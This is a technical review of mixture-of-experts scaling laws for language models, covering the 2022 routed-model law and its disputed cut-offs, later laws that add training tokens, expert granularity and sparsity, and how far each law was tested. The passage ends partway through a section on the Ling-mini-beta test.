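| Form of the law | S-BASE | RL-R | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
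| Separate power laws | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| With the interaction term | 0.0060 | 0.0057 | 0.0060 |
| With interaction and saturation | 0.0058 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| A separate line for each model size | 0.0046 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 |

The interaction term cut the error by between 25% and 37%. Accounting for saturation made little further difference, although Clark and colleagues argued that saturation was clearly visible in the raw losses and would matter more with larger numbers of experts. They consider the last row a lower bound on the error of any formula that covers all model sizes at once. For HASH, the complete law's error is about three times this bound, so it misses some real structure in the data.

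An error of 0.0058 is about 1.3% of the loss if these errors use base-10 logarithms, as the law does, or 0.6% if they use natural logarithms. The larger figure is about the same as the gain from doubling the number of S-BASE experts in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. These errors are for runs within or at the edge of the sweep, so they don't measure how well the law extrapolates.

### Compute, total parameters and effective size

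The constants apply only to models that send each token to one expert and have experts in every second feed-forward layer. Sending each token to two experts changes both the computation and the loss without changing the number of experts. To cover such designs, Clark and colleagues replaced N with F, the computation needed to process a token, and E with B, the total parameter count divided by F. The formula kept the same shape:

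log L = a log F + b log B̂ + c log F log B̂ + d.

They tested this version by sending each token to one, two or four experts and placing experts in a quarter, half or all of the feed-forward layers. The designs followed visibly different curves in terms of N and E but nearly the same curve in terms of F and B, although models with experts in only a quarter of the layers deviated slightly. For the designs they tried, compute per token and total parameters were almost enough to predict the loss. This supports describing an MoE model by two sizes, as most developers now do.

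The law can also translate a routed model into an equivalent dense one. The effective parameter count, N̄, is the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. Setting L(N̄, 1) = L(N, E) and solving gives

N̄ = N^(α(Ê)/α(E_start)) · (Ê/E_start)^(b/α(E_start)), where α(x) = a + c log x.

The dense and routed models fell on a single line when their loss was plotted against N̄. The table applies the formula to S-BASE models with 64 experts, using the rounded constants above. Only the first two rows lie within the range of the experiments.

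| Active parameters | Equivalent dense model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 94 million | 6.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.9 billion | 3.0 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

The equivalent size also depends on the text used for scoring. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model with 370 million parameters on their main test text. The same model matched a dense model with 535 million parameters on the Pile and one with 284 million on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

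### Where the predicted gain reaches zero

The forecast follows directly from the interaction term. The slope of log L with respect to log Ê is

b + c log N.

Since b is negative and c is positive, the slope starts below zero and rises as N grows. It reaches zero when

log N = −b/c, or N = 10^(−b/c).

At this cut-off size, the law gives the same loss for any number of experts. Above it, adding experts raises the predicted loss. Clark and colleagues put the cut-off at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH.

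Because the law includes saturation, it also predicts a limit on how far adding experts can make up for a small base model. Under the law, no routed model with a base below the cut-off size can outperform a dense model of the cut-off size. For S-BASE, that dense model has 937 billion parameters and is trained on the same 130 billion tokens.

These cut-offs lie far outside the data. The largest models in the sweep had 1.3 billion active parameters, and the cut-offs are about 720 times that for S-BASE, 65 times for RL-R and 64 times for HASH. Each cut-off is also an exponential function of the ratio of two small fitted numbers, so it is very sensitive to both. The next table shows the cut-offs recomputed from the published constants, which have three decimals.

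| | Published cut-off | From the rounded constants | Range allowed by the rounding of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | 937 billion | 1 trillion | 230 billion to 5.1 trillion |
| RL-R | 85 billion | 32 billion | 12 billion to 91 billion |
| HASH | 83 billion | 215 billion | 76 billion to 670 billion |

For S-BASE, any value of c between 0.0085 and 0.0095 rounds to 0.009. Dividing 0.108 by these limits gives exponents of 12.7 and 11.4, so the cut-offs differ by a factor of about 22. For the other methods, they differ by a factor of eight or nine. The team presumably used unrounded constants, so rounding does not affect its own figures. But a statistical error of the same size in c would move the cut-off just as far, and the team gave no error range for c.

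"Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models" acknowledges that an error in the second decimal place of b would shift the cut-off by orders of magnitude. For RL-R, a change of 0.01 would lower the cut-off from 85 billion parameters to 9 billion.

Another, rougher check is to extend a straight line through the separately fitted slopes at 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters until it reaches zero. For S-BASE, the best of the three routers, this happens at about 235 billion active parameters, a quarter of the published figure. For RL-R and HASH, it happens at about 80 billion, close to the published figures. The two lower cut-offs therefore seem to depend less on the fitting method than the one for S-BASE.

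The cut-off depends even more on the test text. Clark and colleagues also fitted the version of the law without saturation to losses on five other collections of text, though they did not calculate cut-offs for them. After allowing for rounding, their S-BASE constants imply a cut-off of at most 48 billion active parameters on Curation Corpus, a set of news summaries, and at least 23 trillion on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The fit was noisier on Curation Corpus than on most of the other texts, but a gap of several hundredfold still makes it hard to treat the cut-off as a property of the routing method.

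### Could the shrinking gain come from the formula?

The law has no term for irreducible loss, which may account for some of the shrinking gain. Suppose experts remove a fixed fraction of the reducible loss at every model size. Reducible loss is a smaller share of the total in a larger model, so removing that fraction lowers the total by a smaller percentage. In a formula for the logarithm of the total loss, this would appear as a weaker effect of experts, and c would be positive.

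By a rough calculation, the effect could be large. Clark and colleagues' dense law gives a loss of about 3.2 for the smallest model and 2.2 for the largest. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, close to the value Hoffmann and colleagues first published, the reducible share of the loss falls from 46% in the smallest model to 24% in the largest. The measured benefit of doubling S-BASE experts would then fall by about half, even if doubling them removed the same fraction of reducible loss in both models. The actual slope also fell by about half, from 0.035 to 0.019.

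The match does not prove that the irreducible loss is the cause, because the right constant for these models is uncertain. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the irreducible loss is responsible, the percentage gain from experts shrinks toward zero as models grow, with no cut-off. The sweep covered less than a hundredfold range of model size, and both explanations produce a similar decline within it.

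### The fixed number of training tokens

A larger objection is that every model in the sweep was trained on the same 130 billion tokens. The smallest model had about 8,000 tokens per active parameter, and the largest had 100. A model at the RL-R cut-off of 85 billion parameters would have 1.5, and one at the S-BASE cut-off would have 0.14. The best ratio under the corrected Chinchilla law is about 20, so both cut-offs describe models trained on far too few tokens, which no developer would choose to build.

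Because the token count was fixed, larger models also had fewer training tokens per parameter. It is therefore unclear from the sweep whether experts became less useful because the model was larger or because it had less training for its size. A shortage of data may hurt experts more than the rest of the model, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. If the tokens were divided evenly among 512 experts, each would process about 250 million of the 130 billion.

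Clark and colleagues discussed this limitation at length, writing that their values held only for the token count they had used and that they expected the cut-off to rise with more tokens. In an appendix, they trained additional HASH models of 15 million active parameters with 1, 64, 128 and 512 experts. They trained one set on about 40 billion tokens and another on about 520 billion, four times the usual amount.

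The longer training reduced the loss of the dense model by 0.05 and that of the 512-expert model by 0.07. The advantage of routing therefore grew by 0.02 with more data, in the direction the team expected. This difference is small. In a separate test, models that differed only in their random seed ended up within 0.01 of each other, and the team informally treated 0.02 as the threshold for a meaningful result. The team also tried the longer training only at the smallest model size, so the comparison could not show how far the cut-off would move.

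The same appendix also reported values of b, the effect of adding experts, at intermediate points in the three sets of runs. For models that had seen the same number of tokens, b varied with how far they were through their learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. A law for routed models would therefore need an extra term for tokens, and the small runs would also have to be at a comparable stage of training.

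The team was blunter about the cut-off in its conference slides, also titled *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, writing, "This isn't some fundamental limitation of routing." It described the limits as closely tied to the training setup and the decline in effectiveness as very slow. The paper's conclusion was also optimistic, predicting that routing would still benefit base models of more than 900 billion parameters. Later authors have mostly cited the work for its pessimistic side.

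### One run beyond the sweep

Clark and colleagues trained one larger model, an RL-R model with 64 experts and about 7 billion active parameters, roughly five times as many as the largest model in the sweep. After 100 billion tokens, it performed substantially better than a dense model of the same size.

The large run used four times the sweep's batch size and different router settings, which the team said prevented the law from accurately predicting its performance. But the run did help rule out a very low cut-off. If the RL-R cut-off had been 9 billion, as a change of 0.01 in b would imply, routing should have brought almost no benefit at 7 billion. The team concluded that they were unlikely to have greatly overestimated how well the method scales.

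### How the forecast has held up

The paper ended by recommending routing for any model of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with 64 or 128 experts and each token sent to one of them. The 1.3 billion limit was the largest model size in the sweep, and the law predicted gains well beyond it. The paper also recommended testing new routing methods at several model sizes and with several numbers of experts, because "results on single sizes cannot be extrapolated."

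Developers now use routing in much larger models. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports 49 billion active parameters for Mistral's new model. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists the same number for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 42 billion for an open model in Meta's Muse Spark series. The model cards for two Chinese models give higher counts, 104 billion for *Kimi K3* and 95 billion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 (*qwen3.8 2.4t a95b*).

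| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active parameters relative to the largest model in the 2022 sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 80× |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 73× |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 38× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 38× |
| Muse Spark 1.3/Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 32× |

The advice to use one expert per token is also out of date. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release at the time, uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. Qwen3.8 uses 10 of 512. The advice on the number of experts lasted longer. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues followed it in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), where they fixed their models' total expert capacity at 64 times that of an ordinary feed-forward layer.

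Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are both above the cut-offs for RL-R and HASH, but this is only indirect evidence against those cut-offs. It suggests that the models' developers expected routing to help at around 100 billion active parameters. The 2022 forecast, however, concerned particular routing methods and models trained on 130 billion tokens. Recent models train on far more; Marin 535B-A23B, for example, used 18 trillion tokens, about 140 times as many. A model's size alone also doesn't show how much it gained from its experts. Measuring that gain requires a comparison with a dense model that has the same active parameter count and the same training.

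None of the models in the table comes close to the S-BASE cut-off of 937 billion active parameters, which is nine times the active size of Kimi K3 and nearly twenty times that of Mistral Large 4. Some of the models have more than 937 billion total parameters, but the cut-off applies only to active parameters.

Later research has refuted the broader claim that the gains from experts shrink with scale whatever the token budget. Krajewski and colleagues, and later Tian and colleagues, found that the MoE advantage grows when training tokens increase along with model size. Krajewski and colleagues attributed the earlier forecast to its fixed number of tokens, which leaves a large enough model of either kind badly undertrained. Under those conditions, the dense model can win. On this account, the gains in the 2022 sweep did shrink, but the sweep enlarged models without adding training tokens, which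 developers had little reason to do.

Subsequent laws have therefore included the number of tokens. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares its own formula with five earlier ones, and only Clark and colleagues' formula lacks a term for training data. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* criticizes Clark and colleagues, along with several later studies, for varying the experts while holding the rest of the architecture fixed, which prevented them from seeing how the best attention layers or model shape might change once a model has experts.

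The exact forecast, that S-BASE routing stops helping at 937 billion active parameters after 130 billion tokens, remains untested. A direct test would need a dense model and a routed model of that size. Each would take about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a third of the compute used for Marin 535B-A23B. Testing the RL-R cut-off would take only about 7 × 10²² operations per model. A large developer has enough compute for either test, but the models would be severely undertrained, so there is little practical reason to train them.

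## Laws that add training tokens to model size and expert count

In 2024 and 2025, four teams published laws that combine the token term of the Chinchilla law with variables for experts. Two of these laws contradict the forecast that MoE models lose their advantage at large sizes. No team tested its loss predictions on a model with ten times the active parameters or compute of the runs used to fit its law.

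### The fine-grained law

In the 2022 sweep, every expert was as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues made expert size a variable. They defined granularity, G, as the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. At G = 4, each expert is a quarter as wide, the layer has four times as many experts, and each token uses four of them instead of one. Apart from the router, the active and total parameter counts stay the same.

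Their law adds G to the Chinchilla form:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β.

N is the total number of parameters excluding embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and c is the irreducible loss. G appears only in the size term because extra training tokens lowered the loss by almost the same amount at every granularity. Without the constant a, the formula would predict that a small model with infinitely fine experts could reach the irreducible loss.

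The team fitted the law to more than 100 runs on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens, with G between 1 and 16. The models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, of which 3 million to 85 million were active. All MoE models in the main fit had 64 times the feed-forward parameters of a dense model.

| Constant | MoE law | Dense law |
|---|---|---|
| c (irreducible loss) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
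| α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g | 2.1 | – |
| γ | 0.58 | – |

Raising G from 1 to 16 reduces the size term by only 8%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, that reduction still lowers loss about as much as doubling compute would, before counting the router. Finer experts also need a larger router, so the best G depends on the compute budget. Under the law, the best G is 8 for about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 64 for about 6 × 10²⁴.

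To test the law, the team removed the 20% of runs with the lowest loss and refitted it to the rest. The root-mean-square error was 0.019 on the removed runs, compared with 0.015 for the original fit. Ranking the runs by the fitted law suggests that the removed runs reached about 1.7 times the active parameters and twice the compute of the remaining runs.

*Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa, 2025) allows a rough check at a much larger scale. It compared G = 1 with G = 8 in models of 11 billion and 56 billion total parameters, but did not test a loss forecast. Its models had 8 times the feed-forward parameters of a dense model, while the closest constants in the 2024 paper are for 16 times. Those constants imply that finer experts should lower the loss by 0.058 in the smaller model and 0.048 in the larger one.

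The measured reductions were 0.050 and 0.032 when each token used the equivalent of one full-sized expert, and 0.002 and 0.023 when it used the equivalent of two. The law therefore predicts the direction correctly but overstates the gain, by half for the first type of 56-billion-parameter model and by a factor of two for the second. That model has about 100 times as many total parameters as the largest one used to fit those constants, and the training text also differed.

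### Why the conclusion about shrinking gains changed

Krajewski and colleagues attributed the 2022 forecast to its fixed number of training tokens, which left the largest models undertrained. When they chose the best number of tokens for each compute budget, their law gave the opposite trend. It predicted that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ operations would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that above 10²⁵ operations the dense model would need more than 40 times as much. Their largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the second figure extrapolates to about 500,000 times as much compute.

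Krajewski and colleagues' explanation of the earlier result is less convincing than the new trend. In an appendix, they calculated the model size at which dense and MoE models would have equal loss for a fixed number of training tokens. It was 251 billion parameters for 10 billion tokens, 1.9 trillion for 130 billion, and 10 trillion for 1 trillion. They concluded that this size increases with more training.

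But the calculation uses the same N for both models, and N in the MoE law is the total parameter count. It therefore compares models of equal total size, whereas Clark and colleagues compared models with equal active parameters. The direction of the crossing also contradicts the argument, because with the printed constants the MoE model has a lower loss than the dense model only above the crossing point.

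For equal active parameters and 130 billion training tokens, the same constants predict a lower loss for the MoE model than for the dense model at every size. At 1 trillion active parameters, the predicted loss is 1.73 for an MoE model with G = 1 and 2.01 for a dense model. The fine-grained law therefore contradicts the 2022 cut-off even without extra tokens. However, a model of this size has more than 10,000 times the active parameters of any model in the fit, so the prediction cannot establish that the cut-off is wrong.

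### The joint law

Many of the same researchers then made the number of experts a variable too. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, went back to full-sized experts, with each token using one expert per layer. Their law is

L = a · Ê^δ · N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b · Ê^ω · D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c.

Here N is the number of active parameters, including embeddings, and Ê is the adjusted number of experts from Clark and colleagues' law. The exponents of N and D are negative in this notation. For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, with constants that depend on that number.

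| Constant | Value | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 35.91 | b | 35.98 |
| α | −0.1889 | β | −0.1775 |
| δ | −0.2285 | ω | 0.5529 |
| γ | 0.0098 | ζ | −0.0259 |
| c | 1.3637 | | |

The interaction constant γ is positive, so the size term falls more slowly as N grows when a model has more experts, as Clark and colleagues observed. The other interaction constant, ζ, is negative, so the token term falls faster as the number of training tokens grows when a model has more experts. A sweep with a fixed number of tokens could not show this second effect.

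The law explains the 2022 result more clearly than the crossing-point calculation does. With 130 billion training tokens, it predicts that using eight experts instead of one lowers the loss by 0.12 at 100 million active parameters, 0.08 at 1 billion, 0.05 at 10 billion and about 0.04 at 1 trillion. The gain shrinks when only the model grows, but it levels off above zero.

Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 280 runs with 1 to 32 experts, trained on 500 million to 80 billion tokens. The models had up to 5 billion total parameters. The largest dense models had 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest MoE model had 1.6 billion active parameters. The team made the longer runs by continuing from checkpoints of shorter ones, so many runs were not independent.

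The joint formula had a root-mean-square error of 0.0039 on the 30 runs with the lowest loss, which were held out for validation, and 0.0062 on the runs used to fit it. The largest held-out error was 0.018. Fitting a separate Chinchilla law for each number of experts gave nearly the same errors, 0.0041 and 0.0059, so using one formula for all expert counts loses little accuracy.

This was a modest test of extrapolation. Shorter runs of the largest models stayed in the fit, so the held-out runs were within the fitted range of active parameters. Ranking the published list of runs by the fitted law suggests that the largest held-out run by compute, at about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, used roughly six times as much as the largest fitted run. The held-out runs also influenced the final law, because the team tried many starting points for the fit and kept the constants with the lowest combined error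 on the fitted and held-out runs. The reported error is therefore probably somewhat too low.

### One budget, two models

The published constants allow a direct comparison of a dense model and an 8-expert model trained with the same compute. The two laws are

Dense: L = 1.3637 + 30.36/N^0.1817 + 53.98/D^0.1965

8 experts: L = 1.3637 + 21.83/N^0.1676 + 119.91/D^0.2338.

A budget of 10²¹ operations fixes the product N × D at 10²¹/6, or 1.67 × 10²⁰. The table gives the best split between N and D for this budget and for one ten times larger, using the same calculation as for the Chinchilla law.

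| | Dense, 10²¹ | 8 experts, 10²¹ | Dense, 10²² | 8 experts, 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 18.8 billion | 14.4 billion |
| Total parameters | 5.7 billion | 21 billion | 18.8 billion | 82 billion |
| Training tokens | 29 billion | 44 billion | 89 billion | 116 billion |
| Size term | 0.513 | 0.542 | 0.412 | 0.433 |
| Token term | 0.474 | 0.389 | 0.381 | 0.311 |
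| Predicted loss | 2.350 | 2.295 | 2.157 | 2.107 |

The MoE model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens. Its size term is slightly higher than the dense model's, but its token term is much lower.

Whether the MoE model's advantage grows with the budget depends on the measure. The gap in loss shrinks from 0.055 to 0.050 but stays at about 2.3% of the dense model's loss. The compute a dense model would need to match the MoE model rises from 1.8 to 2.0 times the MoE model's budget, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute at larger scales. Clark and colleagues disagree with the later teams partly because they measured gains in loss or equivalent model size, while the later teams emphasized compute.

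The compute ratio also grows only because of a small difference between two exponents. With the best split, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.0976) for eight experts and C^(−0.0944) for the dense model. The exponents differ by about 0.003, and the team gave no error range for either.

Both budgets exceed the compute used in the 8-expert runs, which had at most 683 million active parameters and used at most 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The smaller budget is about 11 times that maximum compute, and the larger is about 110 times. The largest error in predicted loss seen in validation was 0.018. An error of that size in one of the two predicted losses could change the compute ratio at 10²¹ operations from 1.8 to as low as 1.5 or as high as 2.3.

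### MoE models with equal memory

In the example above, the MoE models need about four times as much memory for their parameters as the dense ones. An MoE model with the same total size as a dense model has fewer active parameters. This might be expected to make it perform worse, but it also reduces the computation per token, so the model can train on more tokens with the same compute budget.

Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this trade-off with models of about 1.1 billion total parameters. The dense model used all of them for each token, the 2-expert model used 709 million, and the 4-expert model used 426 million. With equal compute, both MoE models reached a lower loss than the dense one, even when the dense model was trained on more than its compute-optimal number of tokens.

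The differences were probably small. For a budget of 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would train the dense model on 12 billion tokens, the fitted law predicts losses of 2.619, 2.608 and 2.601. The MoE models also need 36% and 61% fewer operations per token when in use, and they store less temporary data for each token of context.

The result does not hold for every combination of memory and compute. If memory is fixed and the compute budget keeps growing, the MoE model eventually has too few active parameters to make good use of the extra tokens. For a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the law predicts that the best choice is 16 experts at 10²² operations, 8 at 10²³ and a dense model at 10²⁴. The last budget is about 1,900 times the compute of the largest run, so the budget at which dense models become better is uncertain.

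Ludziejewski and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that an MoE model with E experts, for E up to eight, will outperform a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. They limited the rule to eight experts because larger numbers would require far more tokens per active parameter than they used in any of their runs.

### A law with no interaction between size and experts

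Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures*, used a simpler formula:

L = A/(N^α · E^γ) + B/D^β + σ.

N is the training computation per token, E is the number of experts and σ is the irreducible loss. In this law, adding experts reduces the size term by the same percentage at every model size. Clark and colleagues had found that the percentage varies with model size, but the team considered this effect negligible for fewer than 100 experts.

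The study fitted the law to 8-expert models with 183 million and 692 million active parameters, then predicted the training curve of a model with 1.45 billion. This model has 2.1 times as many active parameters as the larger fitted model, and uses about 2.1 times as much compute if the token counts are equal. The study plotted the predicted curve against the measured one and described the fit as good, but did not report the prediction error. All its MoE models had eight experts, so it did not test how loss depends on the number of experts.

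The team also compared how dense and MoE models should divide extra compute, and found that the best model size grows as C^0.507 for dense models and C^0.590 for MoE models. In their formula, the number of experts changes the best size at a given budget but not how fast that size grows, so the two exponents must come from separate fits. They also estimated that MoE models use training data about 16% more efficiently at equal compute.

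### A law that includes the cost of using the model

Adding experts barely changes the training compute, so under a law based only on loss and training compute, more experts will usually look better. *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (Yun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) adds the cost of running the finished model. More experts leave less GPU memory for the temporary data of users' requests, so the GPU can handle fewer requests at once and each generated token costs more.

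Their formula for the loss is

log L = log(A/N^α + B/Ê^β + C/D^γ + F) + d · log N · log Ê,

where N is the size of the dense model on which the MoE model is based and F is a constant. The last term lets the benefit of experts depend on model size, as in the 2022 law. There is no such term for tokens, because the gap between models with different numbers of experts looked constant as training lengthened.

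The team then used measured serving speeds to compare costs. For a given serving cost, models with 4 or 8 experts had the lowest loss, but they needed 2.4 to 4.3 times the training compute of models with more experts to reach the same performance. A better compromise was to make a 16-expert model much smaller than the compute-optimal one and train it on more tokens. With the same training budget, such a model could match a compute-optimal 4-expert model at about half the serving cost.

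These recommendations depend on a law that the team did not test on held-out runs. They fitted it to models with up to 32 experts, based on dense models of 81 million to 679 million parameters and trained on 2.5 billion to 20 billion tokens. The law's error on those runs was about 0.4% of the loss. The cost comparisons used budgets of up to 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 80 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the law.

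The formula is also risky to extrapolate. If d is positive, as the matching constant was in the 2022 law, the last term eventually makes the predicted loss rise as an MoE model grows, even with unlimited data.

### Where the laws agree

Three of the teams published enough to compare how fast the best model size should grow with compute. The exponents below for the fine-grained law follow from its fitted constants, ignoring the router's compute.

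| | Dense model | MoE model | MoE design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.56 | 64 times the feed-forward parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.59 | 8 experts |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.58 | 8 experts |

All three dense exponents are close to the Chinchilla value of one half. The MoE exponents are all higher, so active parameters should grow somewhat faster than tokens. The teams agree on this even though they used different training text and routing methods. But Tian and colleagues later found an exponent of 0.51 for MoE models, so the finding is not settled.

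The theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also predicts that MoE models have the same scaling exponents as dense models when their size is measured in active parameters, and that routing changes only the constants.

The laws disagree more about the individual terms. The fine-grained law has size exponents of 0.115 to 0.126 and an irreducible loss of 0.47, while the joint law has size exponents of 0.168 to 0.182 for dense and 8-expert models and an irreducible loss of 1.36. Some of this difference comes from the different training text. A fit can also compensate for a lower irreducible loss with a term that falls more slowly, as happened with the dense laws.

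They also disagree about whether tokens and experts interact. The joint law predicts that increasing the training data from 2.5 billion to 20 billion tokens, the range Yun and colleagues covered, will raise the advantage of eight experts by about 0.035. At their level of error, Yun and colleagues should have been able to detect that increase, but they saw no change. In Clark and colleagues' small test with longer training, the advantage of routing grew by 0.02, which favours the joint law.

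The laws disagree most about how much compute MoE models save. At 10²⁰ operations, the fine-grained law implies that an MoE model with 64 full-sized experts matches a dense model trained with about 11 times the compute. The joint law gives a ratio of about 3 for 32 experts. Doubling the number of experts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tuning may have contributed, since Krajewski and colleagues used one peak learning rate for every model, while the later team adjusted the rate for model size and number of experts.

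A comparison from Tencent suggests that neither the formulas nor their errors transfer perfectly to other designs. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* refitted two earlier MoE laws, including the fine-grained one, to its own runs. Their average validation errors were 0.018 and 0.015, compared with 0.006 for its own law, which has more variables. The validation models had up to 2.6 times the total parameters of the models used for fitting and were trained on up to twice the tokens.

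### How far the tests reached

The table shows the longest extrapolation each team tested. The factors for the fine-grained and joint laws are estimates from the teams' lists of runs.

| | Active parameters | Compute | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1.7× | 2× | 0.019 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | None (interpolation) | 6× | 0.004 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1× | About 2×, with equal tokens | Not given |
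| Yun and colleagues | None (fitted runs only) | None | No held-out test |

None of these forecasts was preregistered. The tests support using the laws to compare designs within a few times the size of the fitted runs. They provide little evidence about how accurate the laws are at ten times that size, and the teams applied them at much larger sizes still. The fine-grained law's largest recommended model has 1 trillion active parameters and would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 2.5 million times the compute of the largest run used to fit the law.

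## Laws that predict the best sparsity and expert size

The laws with a token term take the number of experts as an input and predict the loss. A developer also has to choose the number of experts, the number each token uses and the size of each expert. Several teams have published laws that predict the best choice for a given compute budget. These predictions are harder to check than predictions of loss, because one large run shows how well one design performed but not whether another would have done better.

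### A formula with a sparsity term

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) defined sparsity, S, as the share of experts that a token does not use. If each token uses 2 of 40 experts, S is 0.95. They trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations and at seven sparsities from 0 (a dense model) to 0.98. For each budget, they fitted a smooth surface that gives loss from total parameters and sparsity.

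When the total parameter count was free to vary, sparser models had a lower loss at every compute budget, up to 98% sparsity. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute. The gain from sparsity stayed about the same over a 33-fold range of compute.

If memory limits the total parameter count, there is a best sparsity. A sparser model has too few active parameters, while a denser one trains on too few tokens within the compute budget. The best sparsity rises with total size. Up to about 500 million total parameters, dense models were best for most compute budgets.

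The paper contradicts itself about how this optimum moves with compute. According to the main analysis and an appendix, a larger budget lowers the best sparsity for a given total size, while the closing discussion gives the opposite direction. The team's fitted law can help settle the matter:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e.

N is the total parameter count and D the number of training tokens.

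| Constant | Value | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 16,612.5 | α | 0.5962 |
| b | 5,455.67 | β | 0.3954 |
| c | 0.4598 | λ | −0.1666 |
| d | 17.26 | δ | 0.1603 |
| e | 0.94 | γ | 0.1595 |

Because λ is negative, the third term falls as sparsity rises. The fourth term rises with sparsity. Its two exponents are almost equal, so it depends roughly on (1 − S)N, an estimate of the number of active parameters.

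With that estimate, the law predicts that the best share of active experts for a model of 10 billion total parameters is 1.7% at 10²⁰ operations and 5.8% at 10²¹. The best sparsity therefore falls as compute grows, as in the main analysis. With more compute, the model already trains on plenty of tokens, so reducing the computation per token helps less.

The law extrapolated poorly to higher sparsity. Abnar and colleagues left all the models with 98% sparsity out of the fit and then predicted their losses. These models had 50 experts per active expert, only 2.5 times the maximum of 20 in the fitted models. The law explained 99% of the variation in loss on the fitted runs but 68% on the held-out ones, and the root-mean-square error rose from 0.024 to 0.076, roughly 3% of the loss.

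### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group fitted a law that directly predicts "efficiency leverage", which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss.

They started from a design with 64 experts, of which each token used two, plus one shared expert. They then varied one feature at a time, using compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Each model trained on more than three times its compute-optimal number of tokens, because developers often train for longer than the optimum.

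The loss kept falling as the activation ratio, the share of experts that process a token, dropped from 100% to 0.8%. As the experts became smaller and more numerous, the loss first fell and then rose. It was lowest at a granularity of about 12 at every budget, where granularity is twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert. Other choices mattered less. One shared expert was enough for large models, and attention could take 20% to 50% of the computation with little effect on loss.

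The law combines the activation ratio A, the granularity G and the compute budget C:

Leverage = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ (log G)²).

Â is an adjusted activation ratio, equal to A + 0.0163 with the fitted constants. The other constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. The formula reproduces the team's published predictions if the logarithm of C is base 10 and the logarithm of G is base 2. The table shows the formula's results for designs with a granularity of 12.

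| Activation ratio | Leverage at 10²⁰ operations | At 10²² | At 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |

Under this law, more sparsity always helps, but the gains shrink as sparsity increases. Because Â cannot fall below 0.0163, even an unlimited number of experts would give a leverage of only about 14 at 10²² operations.

The team calculated leverage from power laws with no irreducible loss term. This omission probably does not explain why leverage grows with compute. If experts multiplied effective compute by the same factor at every scale, the MoE models would be further along the same flattening curve than the dense models. Power laws fitted to the two would then converge as compute grew, and leverage would seem to shrink.

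### The Ling-mini-beta test

The law predicted that a model with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12 would have a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² operations. This compute budget was about 33 times the largest in the architecture experiments. To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, a model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. The model used 12 of its 384 experts and one shared expert for each token. They also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens.

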